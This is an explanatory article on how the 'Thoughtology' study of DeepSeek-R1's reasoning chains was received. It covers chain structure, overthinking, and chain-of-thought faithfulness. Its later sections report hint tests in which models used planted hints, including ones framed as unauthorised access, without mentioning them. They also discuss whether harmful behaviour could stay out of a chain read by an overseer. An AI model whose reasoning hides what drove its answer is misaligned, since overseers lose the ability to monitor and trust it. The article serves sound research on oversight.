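# How the "Thoughtology" Study of DeepSeek-R1 Was Received in Debates on Reasoning-Model Transparency

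## The study and how it entered the debate

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. This text is called its reasoning chain. On a mathematics problem, the model may restate the question, try a method, reach a number, check it and try another method in the chain. It then writes its reply to the user.

OpenAI introduced the approach to the public with its model o1 in September 2024, but showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. Outside researchers could measure o1's accuracy but not read its reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which prints its full chain before the answer. R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Some early users valued the visible chain more than the model's low price. "The best part is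 that you see the chain of thought," wrote the newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz in *On DeepSeek's r1*, though he ranked R1's answers slightly below o1's in quality.

About ten weeks after DeepSeek-R1 was released, a group of 17 researchers centred on McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, published a long study of its reasoning chains. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes R1 as the first reasoning model to give access to its chains and proposes "Thoughtology" as the name of a field that would study them. It also calls a chain a "thought", a word that other researchers dispute.

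### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model the study compares it with. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning alone, in which a model attempts problems and a scoring rule rewards right answers. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning, but training was slow and the output was untidily formatted and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples, and then used reinforcement learning. Later stages reused text that models from earlier stages had generated, and a last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour as well as correct reasoning.

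R1's reasoning chains include "Hmm", expressions of self-doubt and statements of confidence, so they read much like a person thinking aloud. Marjanović and colleagues warn that DeepSeek probably filtered its training data heavily, and corrected some of it afterwards, so that the examples would show certain patterns of reasoning. The human-sounding style may therefore come largely from this curation, and does not necessarily show that the model developed human ways of reasoning by itself.

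R1's parameters and reasoning chains are open, but DeepSeek has published few details of the data that shaped them, so the authors could not settle the point. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published later by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, marks the company down for a similar gap, with a score of 0 on its methods of acquiring data.

### What the authors examined

The authors sent their questions to the full 671-billion-parameter model through a commercial service and set no cap on the length of its output. They began by reading chains by hand and looking for parts that recur, and arrived at four stages:

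- **Problem definition:** the model restates the task and what it has to find.
- **Blooming cycle:** the model breaks the problem into smaller ones, solves them and reaches an interim answer. This is usually the longest single cycle.
- **Reconstruction cycles:** the model reconsiders that first solution, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively". There may be many of these.
- **Final decision:** the model declares itself confident and commits to an answer.

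A school arithmetic problem shows the sequence. A robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. R1 restates the question, works out that half of two is one, and adds one to two to get three. It then checks more than once whether "half that much" could refer to something else, rejects that possibility each time, and answers three.

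To check that the four stages fit more than a few hand-picked cases, the authors had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 400 chains using rules and examples they had written. They then inspected the labels themselves. The chains came in equal numbers from mathematics problems, tests of whether the model follows the information it is given, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests.

The authors also compare the stages with an outline of human problem solving from psychology. R1 rarely starts with a quick guess or a solution borrowed from a similar problem, as people often do, and goes straight into a worked approach. It also plans as it goes, while people may plan first and carry out the plan afterwards. Its last stage adds little checking because R1 has already checked its work in the reconstruction cycles.

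The rest of the study covers a much wider range of topics. Its statement of contributions lists who worked on which part. According to the statement, Sara Vera Marjanović and Karolina Stańczak helped design and implement every experiment, so the table names them only for the analysis they also carried out.

| Part of the study | What the authors examined | Contributors to the experiments |
|---|---|---|
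| Structure of chains | The four stages, across four kinds of task | Marjanović, Stańczak |
| Length | Accuracy at different chain lengths, in competition mathematics and multiplication | Arkil Patel, Amirhossein Kazemnejad |
| Long contexts | Performance on very long inputs | Patel |
| Misleading contexts | Context faithfulness: how far R1 follows information in the prompt | Parishad BehnamGhader, Patel |
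| Safety | Answers to harmful requests, and the use of R1 against other models | Mehar Bhatia, Nicholas Meade |
| Language and culture | Behaviour in English, Chinese and Hindi | Aditi Khandelwal, Dongchan Shin |
| Human language processing | Sentences that people find hard to parse | Gaurav Kamath, Austin Kraft |
| Drawing and physical simulation | Pictures built from text characters, and reasoning about physical scenes | Benno Krojer, Xing Han Lù |
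| Control of length | Whether a model can keep to a set budget of text | Vaibhav Adlakha, Milad Aghajohari, Kazemnejad |

Marjanović, the first author, was a doctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen and Mila. She co-led the framing, writing and editing with Kamath and Marius Mosbach. Siva Reddy of McGill and Mila started the project and conceived its overall frame. Bhatia and Meade did most of the work on the safety experiments, which produced some of the study's most alarming results. Marjanović helped design those experiments but did not run them.

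The main findings in the abstract are that R1 has a "sweet spot" of chain length beyond which accuracy falls, tends to ruminate on approaches already examined, and has greater safety vulnerabilities than V3. Less noticed parts of the study point to a related weakness. When R1 draws with text characters, it struggles to improve on a draft and often starts over. When asked to reason about a physical scene, it uses equations where working forward in small steps might serve better. "Thoughtology" attributes these problems to R1's poor management of its own reasoning, both in choosing an approach and in keeping track of progress. The paper places R1 at "System 1.5", between the fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking and the slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

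The authors describe every part of the study as an initial investigation. Some analyses rest on reading a fairly small number of reasoning chains by hand. The others use existing datasets, rarely large ones and rarely many for any one question, partly because querying R1 was expensive. The authors concede that these sizes could affect statistical significance. They expect that repeating the experiments at scale would show no major qualitative differences, but they did not test this.

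The choice of model also limits the study. Because OpenAI withheld o1's reasoning chains, the authors had no direct comparison for several analyses, and they say they cannot tell how far their findings describe reasoning models in general. V3 provides a baseline for what changed between a non-reasoning model and R1, but it has no comparable chains of its own.

### From preprint to journal

Marjanović (2025) announced the study on the social network Bluesky on 1 April 2025, with a link to the project's website. The paper on the preprint server arXiv is dated 2 April, but on 11 April Marjanović posted that it was "now on Arxiv".

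Reddy meanwhile spoke at *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* (2025), a workshop that the Montreal research consortium IVADO ran with the Simons Institute in Berkeley, California. The agenda lists the talk on the afternoon of 2 April without a title. It was very probably about the study, since a recording of a talk by Reddy carries the study's name and the authors thank people at the institute's workshops for feedback on the work.

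*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the study in 2026. In the "Post-submission" section of the journal version, Patel and the other authors return to the question they had left open about other models. Several more open-weight reasoning models had appeared by then, and the authors repeated parts of their analysis on two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, using two sets of mathematics problems.

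Qwen3's chains fit the four stages well, and it spends most of its text on reconstruction, as R1 does. The chains of gpt-oss are much shorter and lack the reconstruction cycles. For example, one problem asks for the sum of three values of a simple function. Qwen3 works out the values, adds them, writes "Wait, is that right?", and then computes everything again before it settles on the same fraction. gpt-oss gives the three values and their sum once, and its chain ends there. In both newer models, as in R1, accuracy rises and then falls as chains grow.

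With these additions, the four-stage description covers two models and has one clear exception, so it cannot serve as a general account of how reasoning models write. The finding about length has some support beyond R1. The new tests cover only mathematics, so the results on safety, culture, drawing and language processing are still findings about R1 alone. The abstract of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2026) matches the preprint's and does not mention the newer models, so someone who reads only the abstract will not learn about the new tests or the exception to the four-stage description.

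### First reactions and later citations

The clearest early sign of interest came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and discuss new papers. A co-author submitted the study there on 11 April 2025, and it placed third among the site's papers of the day. A day later, a podcast series on new research released an episode about it. Metacast's listing for the episode, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), shows 33 upvotes for the paper.

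That is respectable attention for a preprint, but it produced little argument. Apart from a post by one of the authors and an automated list of similar papers, the Hugging Face page for *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) holds two comments. One complains about experts who use "misleading or inaccurate terminology" to appeal to the public. The other is a long welcome to Thoughtology as a science of quantum machine consciousness, and it reads like a parody. Neither discusses the paper's experiments. The first touches on a serious question about vocabulary, but its author gives no reasons.

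There is little other public discussion that names the study. Marjanović gave a podcast interview about how reasoning models work, and in a written summary the host highlighted overthinking, the wider term for reasoning longer than a problem needs. A web search found no posts naming the study on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI safety takes place. Researchers there and elsewhere have argued a great deal about whether readable chains make models safer, but that argument has its own sources and can't be counted as a response to this study just because it covers the same subject.

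The survey by Hu and colleagues is one academic paper confirmed to cite the study, though it uses it rather narrowly. The survey covers how reasoning models learn, reason and fail, but it cites the study in a single sentence, which lists the four stages of a reasoning chain from problem definition to final decision. It treats these stages as the broadest level of description, then discusses papers that classify chains sentence by sentence or represent them as trees and graphs. It relies on other work to discuss self-reflection, the behaviour closest to rumination.

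Hu and colleagues' survey borrows vocabulary from the study but does not use its measurements. One survey cannot establish how the whole literature uses the study, but this one shows how a finding can change slightly when another paper condenses it. Hu and colleagues describe the stages as ones that "models" go through and the reconstruction cycles as a means of self-correction. The study described R1, and gpt-oss does not follow the same stages. Marjanović and colleagues also did not find that the cycles mainly correct mistakes. They report that most cycles verify an interim answer and that many return to things the model has already checked.

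## Repeated re-checking and the cost of long reasoning

On mathematics problems, R1 writes most of its reasoning chain after its first solution, or "bloom". The reconstruction cycles that follow account for most of the difference in chain length between kinds of task. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* uses the word "rumination" for short cycles during reconstruction in which R1 goes back over an approach it has already examined.

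### Which cycles count as rumination

The robe problem is a small example of repeated re-checking. R1 reaches the answer, three bolts, in its bloom, then tests the same assumption about "half that much" in every reconstruction cycle and gets the same sum. One check is reasonable, since the answer depends on how one reads the phrase. The authors call this re-checking rumination because R1 keeps questioning a reading it has already confirmed.

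A harder problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table when three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Treating the three as a block gives the correct answer, 5! × 3! = 720, which R1 finds in its bloom. In cycle 2 it fixes Pierre's seat instead and gets 240, the number of seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Cycle 13 produces 240 again and raises the question of which answer is right. In cycle 18 R1 starts a new formula and immediately drops it, and in cycle 20 another way of counting gives 480.

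"Thoughtology" uses the term "re-bloom" for a long cycle that follows a new approach to its end, as in cycles 2 and 20. Cycle 13 is an example of rumination, and cycle 18 is an example of an abandoned idea. Re-blooms are most common just after the bloom but occasionally appear later. A chain with many reconstruction cycles may therefore contain a lot of real exploration.

Overthinking covers more than rumination, since a long-winded first solution to an easy sum is overthinking even if it repeats nothing. The authors accept that moderate rumination may help R1 verify its work. A chain with ordinary rumination still reaches an answer, but in some failed attempts at tasks involving large code repositories, R1 kept returning to the same impasse in what looked like an infinite loop.

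"Thoughtology" compares reconstruction with self-consistency, a technique in which a model solves a problem several times and takes the majority answer. That technique depends on the attempts being different, so cycles that resemble each other, sometimes word for word, add little evidence. The authors also could not determine how R1 chooses between contradictory interim answers, or what makes it stop after a given number of cycles.

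### Two measures of repetition

The study measures rumination in two ways. One is the share of five-word sequences in a chain that are repeats. The other is word entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly over a larger vocabulary. The authors divide it by the logarithm of the text's length:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the text, and p(w) is the share of them that are w. The result is 1 if every word is different, and it falls as words repeat.

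The line "so the total is three wait so the total is three" has 11 words and therefore 7 overlapping five-word sequences. Only 6 are distinct, because "so the total is three" occurs twice, so one sequence in seven, or about 14%, is a repeat. (The published definition does not specify whether both copies count, which would make it two in seven.) Five distinct words each have a share of 2/11 and "wait" has a share of 1/11, which gives an entropy of 2.55 bits. Dividing by log₂ 11 (3.46) gives about 0.74.

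Both measures track wording, so they can miss a repeated idea. If the line read "so the total is three wait two plus one makes three", it would contain the same check, but no five-word sequence would repeat and the entropy score would rise to 0.95. The measures can also mistake progress for repetition, since a model that substitutes three different numbers into one function may use nearly the same sentence each time.

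Length is also a problem because each new five-word sequence in a longer chain has more earlier text to match. The entropy measure divides by log₂ N to correct for length, but this correction is incomplete because a writer's vocabulary grows more slowly than the text. A writer who uses the same 500 words equally often would score about 0.90 on a text of 1,000 words and 0.67 on one of 10,000.

The authors found more verbatim repetition and less varied wording on harder mathematics problems, and some evidence that wrong chains repeat more than correct ones. But harder problems tend to draw longer chains, and R1's wrong chains were longer on average than its correct ones, so length alone may explain some of the difference. The authors report that rumination rates across their four kinds of task did not follow chain length. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares four averages from very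 different kinds of text. Scoring excerpts of equal length from the same kind of problem would be a better test. The abstract's statement that rumination obstructs further exploration rests mainly on the chains the authors read, since neither measure can detect obstruction.

### Accuracy at different lengths

The main length experiment used the 30 problems of AIME-24, the 2024 edition of a difficult American mathematics competition. The authors generated 50 chains for each problem, 1,500 in all, and allowed up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per chain. They sorted each problem's chains into five bins by length and calculated the accuracy in each bin. For several problems, accuracy rose with length to a peak, the "sweet spot", and then fell.

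Each bin held ten chains on average, so the curve for any one problem is noisy. The authors therefore rescaled the lengths for each problem to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. The averaged curve still rose and then fell.

For multiplication, the authors used 40 pairs of numbers at each size and generated six chains per pair. R1 was always right on numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than 12 digits, regardless of chain length. The sweet spot appeared only for numbers of 7 to 11 digits, where R1 could solve some of the problems but not all, and accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer.

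A third experiment used GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems that includes the robe. With no token limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens per problem. The authors cut off its reasoning at budgets between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made it answer from what it had written. They could remove nearly half of the tokens without a substantial loss of accuracy. This shows that much of the text on easy problems is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the extra text does any harm.

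The AIME results do not establish that length causes error. Comparing chains for the same problem rules out one other explanation, that hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers. But one run on a problem may happen to begin with a bad approach. The model will then write more while it looks for another, and it will also be wrong more often. Stopping that run early would only produce the wrong answer sooner. Any chain that reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer would presumably also have counted as long and wrong.

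The authors suggest two explanations for why long reasoning can fail. R1 may take a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, in which case the length is a symptom of the failure. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and finish with a different one, in which case the extra reasoning causes the failure. The authors give an example of each but do not count how often each occurs.

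They also write that their results are not evidence against test-time scaling, the practice of letting a model reason for longer to get better answers. A hard problem may need a much longer chain of reasoning than an easy one, but accuracy on either may still drop past a certain length.

A better causal test would control the length of the reasoning directly. The authors tried this by giving R1 a budget in the prompt, from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and telling it to take the budget "very seriously". R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens regardless. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened the chains by only 5%, and accuracy did not correlate with the budget.

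They had more success with a small, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on an arithmetic puzzle with a reward for staying within 100 tokens of its budget. The model kept to its budgets and was more accurate with larger ones, though it remained less accurate than a model trained without the length reward. This gain from longer reasoning was for one small model on one puzzle, with chains far shorter than R1's on AIME.

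The later tests on Qwen3 and gpt-oss help separate the effect of length from that of rumination. Both models showed the sweet spot, and in both, correct chains were shorter on average than wrong ones. Qwen3's chains are even longer than R1's, but gpt-oss lacks reconstruction cycles, so the length effect does not require them. The result also fits the view that a long chain is often just a sign that a run is going badly, which could happen with any style of reasoning.

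Hu and colleagues cite the study for this finding as well as for the four stages. Their survey lists it with four other papers that report accuracy rising and then falling as chains grow. The survey also summarises *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that models reason for longer as problems become more complex, but only up to a point, after which their chains get shorter even when they have enough tokens left. A short chain can therefore mean that the problem was easy, or that it was hard and the model ended its reasoning early. This result differs from the sweet spot, which comes from comparing chains of different lengths for the same problem.

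### Experiments that shorten the chain

Other researchers have shortened reasoning chains directly. The next four papers address the same question as the "Thoughtology" study but do not cite it, so they are parallel research rather than responses.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it nearly impossible for a model to produce the words that often open a reconstruction cycle. To choose the words, they ran QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, 32 times on a set of competition problems and collected those that most often marked a new turn in its reasoning. The list includes "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "maybe". For comparison, they used a prompt meant to make the model skip its reasoning.

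| QwQ-32B on | Normal | Words blocked | Prompt to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.25%, 7,542 tokens | 95.50%, 5,267 tokens | 72.50%, 4,265 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 73.33%, 14,142 tokens | 71.33%, 11,907 tokens | 46.67%, 7,980 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67%, 15,240 tokens | 68.00%, 10,548 tokens | 40.00%, 8,167 tokens |

Blocking the words shortened the text by 16% to 31% and left accuracy roughly unchanged. The AIME changes amount to only two or three answers out of 150, from five runs of 30 problems. The gain on AMC 2023, an easier competition, is larger. But Wang and colleagues counted a chain as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing, so shorter chains could improve the score just because more of them finished.

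The method also does not remove re-checking entirely. In one example, Qwen3-32B normally derived the same algebra five times, and with the words blocked it still checked its work at two points. The experiment therefore shows only that these models can do without much of their re-checking.

Smaller models fared worse, with three Qwen3 models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning losing more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The method used to shorten a chain also affects accuracy. On an earlier version of QwQ-32B, blocking the words cut AIME 2024 chains from 8,979 tokens to 5,764 and left accuracy at 42%. A method that trains the model to write less cut them to 4,289 tokens, and accuracy fell to 33%.

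Changing the prompt can also reduce re-checking. In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They had another language model check the answers for "self-doubt", meaning repeated verification of information that is already correct. This is narrower than rumination, which can also involve a wrong idea. The checking model found self-doubt in about 6% of answers to GSM8K and 62% of answers to MATH-500, a harder set of problems.

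Peng and colleagues then told the model to check whether the question contained all the necessary information and, if it did, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On MATH-500, self-doubt fell to 38%, average length fell from 3,058 to 2,141 tokens, and accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.6%. But on GSM8K, self-doubt rose to 17% and length barely changed. The prompt combines two instructions, so the experiment cannot show which one had the effect. The results also depend on how well the judging model can tell redundant checks from useful ones.

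One way to estimate the waste is to find where a model first reaches its final answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* for five models, including three trained on R1's outputs, by asking for a trial answer after every step. They found that 41% to 52% of tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. This only approximates the share of useless text, because the final answer may be wrong, and a model may leave an answer, consider others and come back to it.

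The same paper shows the risk of stopping too soon. Min and colleagues tested one rule that stops when the model gives a trial answer with high confidence, and another that stops after three identical trial answers in a row. The confidence rule stopped on a wrong answer 44% of the time, and the identical-answer rule did so 64% of the time. In 42% and 55% of those cases, respectively, the model would have corrected itself if it had continued, so much of the text that looks redundant at the time is still useful.

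To improve on these rules, they trained a small model to recognise when a reasoning step adds nothing new, even if the wording has changed. Their system looks for a redundant step first and only then checks whether the answer is stable. It cut token use by 26% on average while preserving accuracy. This addresses the main weakness of counting repeated words, but the detector normally compares each step only with the one before it, so it would miss a return to a much earlier idea, such as when R1 went back in cycle 13 to the count from cycle 2. When the researchers had it compare each step with all earlier ones, accuracy fell, because a step can resemble an old one and still move the solution forward.

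*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that extra reasoning can do harm. It distinguishes verbose overthinking, where a model reaches the correct answer and keeps it, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches the correct answer but ends with a wrong one. Like Min and colleagues, the researchers asked the model for an answer after every step. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 ended with the right answer in 58.3% of cases but had given it at some point in 91.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 55.8% and 77.9%.

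These gaps show that models do abandon correct answers, as "Thoughtology" suggested, but not how much accuracy a better stopping rule could recover. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each chain at its first correct answer, which requires knowing the answer in advance. A model that moves between the options of a multiple-choice question will also sometimes land on the right one by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gaps, because in their tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking was about twice as common when the model had to write its own answer as when it chose from a list.

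They also tried a rule that needs no advance knowledge, again on questions with images. It stopped a model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. The average length of reasoning fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rule removed some reasoning that would have brought the model back to the right answer.

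## What readable reasoning reveals about a model

R1's reasoning chains are often longer than its answers need, but they let outsiders read what the model wrote on the way to an answer. Researchers use the word "faithful" for more than one thing that a reader might want from this text, so it helps to separate three properties:

- **Context faithfulness:** how far a model follows information given in the prompt.
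- **Chain faithfulness:** how far a reasoning chain reflects what actually produced the answer.
- **Monitorability:** whether a chain holds enough information for an overseer to notice problem behaviour, even if it is incomplete.

If a prompt contains a false claim and the model repeats it, the model is faithful to its context. Its chain of thought is unfaithful if it argues for the same answer on other grounds and never mentions the claim. An overseer might still notice that the argument makes no sense, which would make the chain monitorable.

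### Following false information

In its section "Faithfulness and Reliance on Context", *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* measures context faithfulness. The researchers took 100 questions from an existing dataset and had a small OpenAI model write a false passage and a matching false answer for each. R1 gave the false answer 78% of the time, the same rate as V3. When the passage was irrelevant to the question, R1 declined to answer 94% of the time and V3 93%.

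The two models score alike, but R1's chains also show how it handles a passage that conflicts with its own knowledge. One passage places the Arctic Circle at Oslo. In its chain, R1 recalls that Oslo lies at about 60° north and the Arctic Circle at about 66.5°, suggests that the passage may be wrong, and decides to follow it anyway. Its final answer is "Oslo". Someone who read only the answer would not learn that R1 had produced the correct latitudes. The "Thoughtology" study describes noticing the conflict and following the passage as R1's general behaviour in the chains examined, but does not count how often it happened.

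A second experiment gave R1 example sentences labelled as positive or negative, with some of the labels deliberately wrong. R1 classified 98% of new sentences correctly when all the labels were right, but 6% when all were reversed, because it followed the examples. Its chains were longest, at about 2,400 tokens on average, when three-quarters of the labels were wrong and no simple rule fitted them. In one of these chains, R1 settled on the theory that a sentence is positive if it contains the letter "e" an even number of times. The experiment cannot show whether the chain was faithful, meaning whether that theory determined R1's answer.

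### What the study found about chain faithfulness

The study has only two pieces of evidence on what readable reasoning reveals about a model, and both are side results. One comes from a task in which R1 used text characters to draw single objects, such as a dog or a lacrosse stick, and hybrids, such as a dog crossed with a shark. R1 often labelled a draft in its chain of thought as final and then gave the user a different picture. Even for the lacrosse stick, where it reused earlier parts unusually well, the final version had a new net and a repositioned handle. For a cross between a bear and a penguin, the chain of thought contained plausible drafts, but the final picture was nearly illegible.

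These mismatches show that R1's answer does not always match the conclusion of its reasoning chain. They are weaker evidence that the chain hides the real cause of the answer, because drawing one character at a time is difficult and R1 may have failed to reproduce its own draft.

The other piece of evidence is R1's stated confidence. R1 may write that it is sure of a result and then check the same result again, so its stated confidence does not seem to predict when it will stop. The authors observed this by reading reasoning chains and did not measure how well confidence predicts stopping.

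"Thoughtology" treats both results cautiously, saying in its discussion that "deeper investigation is needed to make stronger claims of faithfulness". It encourages others to test how reasoning steps relate to the final answer and to later steps.

The papers confirmed to cite the study don't present it as proof that R1's chains are faithful or unfaithful, mainly because they cite it for other things. The survey by Hu and colleagues uses it for the four stages and the effect of length. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites it alongside other work as showing that reasoning models re-evaluate themselves.

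### Hint tests

To test chain faithfulness directly, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the answer. They usually create these by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without the hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it. Several groups have done this with R1, though not in response to "Thoughtology".

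The best-known test came out on 3 April 2025, a day after the date on the study's preprint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises the work, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models hints to the answers and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others supplied the answer with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system. When R1 used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time on average, compared with 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, R1's rate was 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

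Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test and found that when a professor's supposed opinion changed R1's answer, the chain described this influence 59% of the time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the matching figure for V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, as 7%. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also scores R1 32.8 percentage points higher than V3 on its own monitorability measure when the hint involves unethically obtained information. R1's chains may be incomplete, but they reveal more about hints than V3's text does.

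In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. They added hints that the answer was A, which was true for 146 of the puzzles. The strong hint was a supposed developer's note saying that A was correct, and a weaker one presented A as the user's own guess. They looked at every response, including those where the answer stayed the same. The paper does not cite "Thoughtology".

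| Test on R1 | Responses counted | Chains that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all hint types | R1 used the hint | 39% |
| Anthropic, class including unauthorised access | R1 used the hint | 19% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | Answer changed | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers, strong hint | Answer changed to the wrong one suggested | 30 of 31 |
| Cornish and Rogers, strong harmful hint | All | 94.6% |
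| Cornish and Rogers, strong helpful hint | All | 1.4% |
| Cornish and Rogers, weak harmful hint | All | 29.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers, weak helpful hint | All | 4% |

Among changed answers, R1 therefore mentioned the hint 19% to 97% of the time, depending on the test, so no single percentage can describe how faithful its chains are in general. The difficulty of the questions is one likely reason for the range. R1 solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without any hint, so a false note contradicted a deduction it had already written out, and it often discussed the conflict in its chain. In Anthropic's test, R1's rate was 32% lower, in relative terms, on graduate-level science questions than on an easier set, according to the researchers' summary on the Alignment Forum.

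The low figure for helpful hints is harder to interpret because R1 could have solved the puzzle without the hint, in which case leaving it out would be accurate. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model must still choose to ignore the hint, and that a faithful chain would include this choice. This standard is demanding because a chain would have to include everything the model disregarded.

Their evidence on re-checking is stronger. Without a hint, about 62% of chains included a second check of the answer. A strong helpful hint reduced the share to 45%, although only two chains mentioned the hint. But the researchers identified re-checking partly from phrases such as "double-check", so they measured a change in what R1 wrote and could not observe the computation behind it. They also ran R1 on their own hardware without stating the model's size, so the results may not describe the full model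 that "Thoughtology" tested.

Planted hints are artificial, but chains of thought can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used realistic prompts with no added bias and reports that R1 answered 5.3% of question pairs unfaithfully, compared with 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Changing the chain

Another method is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the model does not depend on the text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. When researchers delete that step, the model still answers 12 because it has other ways to reach the answer, such as recalling it from memory.

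Yang and colleagues did the reverse, inserting bad reasoning. They used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so their results describe these smaller models, not R1 itself. They began each model's chain with empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated problem, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question, then let the model continue.

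When the researchers showed the models a passage and asked whether it addressed the question, the larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. But when their own reasoning began with the same kind of passage, they tended to continue it. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell 92% from its original level. With short unrelated passages, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

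The researchers read 30 failed chains from the largest model. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the unrelated passage. Yet in 29 of the 30, it appeared to reconsider at least once. It rechecked a step within the wrong problem without identifying the problem itself as wrong. A "Wait" in a chain therefore does not guarantee that the model is reviewing its whole approach.

These results show that the text of a chain can strongly affect the answer. Barez and colleagues call such a chain "causal" but not necessarily faithful, because it can omit other things that affected the answer. They also warn that edited text may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's reaction to it may be unrepresentative. The warning applies to Yang and colleagues' inserted passages, since a model rarely starts work on an unrelated problem by itself.

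### Does an incomplete chain help an overseer?

If chains leave out important influences, it may seem that reading them is pointless. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that people often draw this conclusion from the hint tests. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. The argument has four steps:

1. Something in the prompt changes the model's answer.
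2. The chain does not mention it.
3. An overseer who reads the chain therefore cannot tell that it happened.
4. Harmful behaviour would stay out of the chain as easily as a simple hint does.

If all four hold, chains are useless for oversight.

The hint tests are good evidence that prompts change answers and that chains of thought often omit this, but the exact rates are uncertain because a model may switch to the hinted answer by chance. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's paper corrects for random guessing, but METR argues that the correction misses cases where a model rules out some options and guesses among the rest.

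Barez and colleagues make the broadest case that omissions are systematic. In their view, a chain of thought is faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the conclusion, and it discloses everything relevant that led there. They argue that current models are poorly suited to this because they process information along many parallel paths, while a chain is a single sequence of sentences. For example, research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate resembling a lookup table with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

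Barez and colleagues mainly criticize the use of chains of thought as explanations. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor who reads a convincing rationale may trust a diagnosis that is based on an irrelevant pattern in a scan. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chains for communication, but checking them by other means before relying on them as explanations.

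*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are flawed evidence because they treat omission as unfaithfulness, and so assume that a step-by-step narrative could capture a model's whole internal computation. Barez and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they accept that a chain of thought can be useful without matching every internal step. The disagreement is largely over how much a chain can omit and still count as an explanation.

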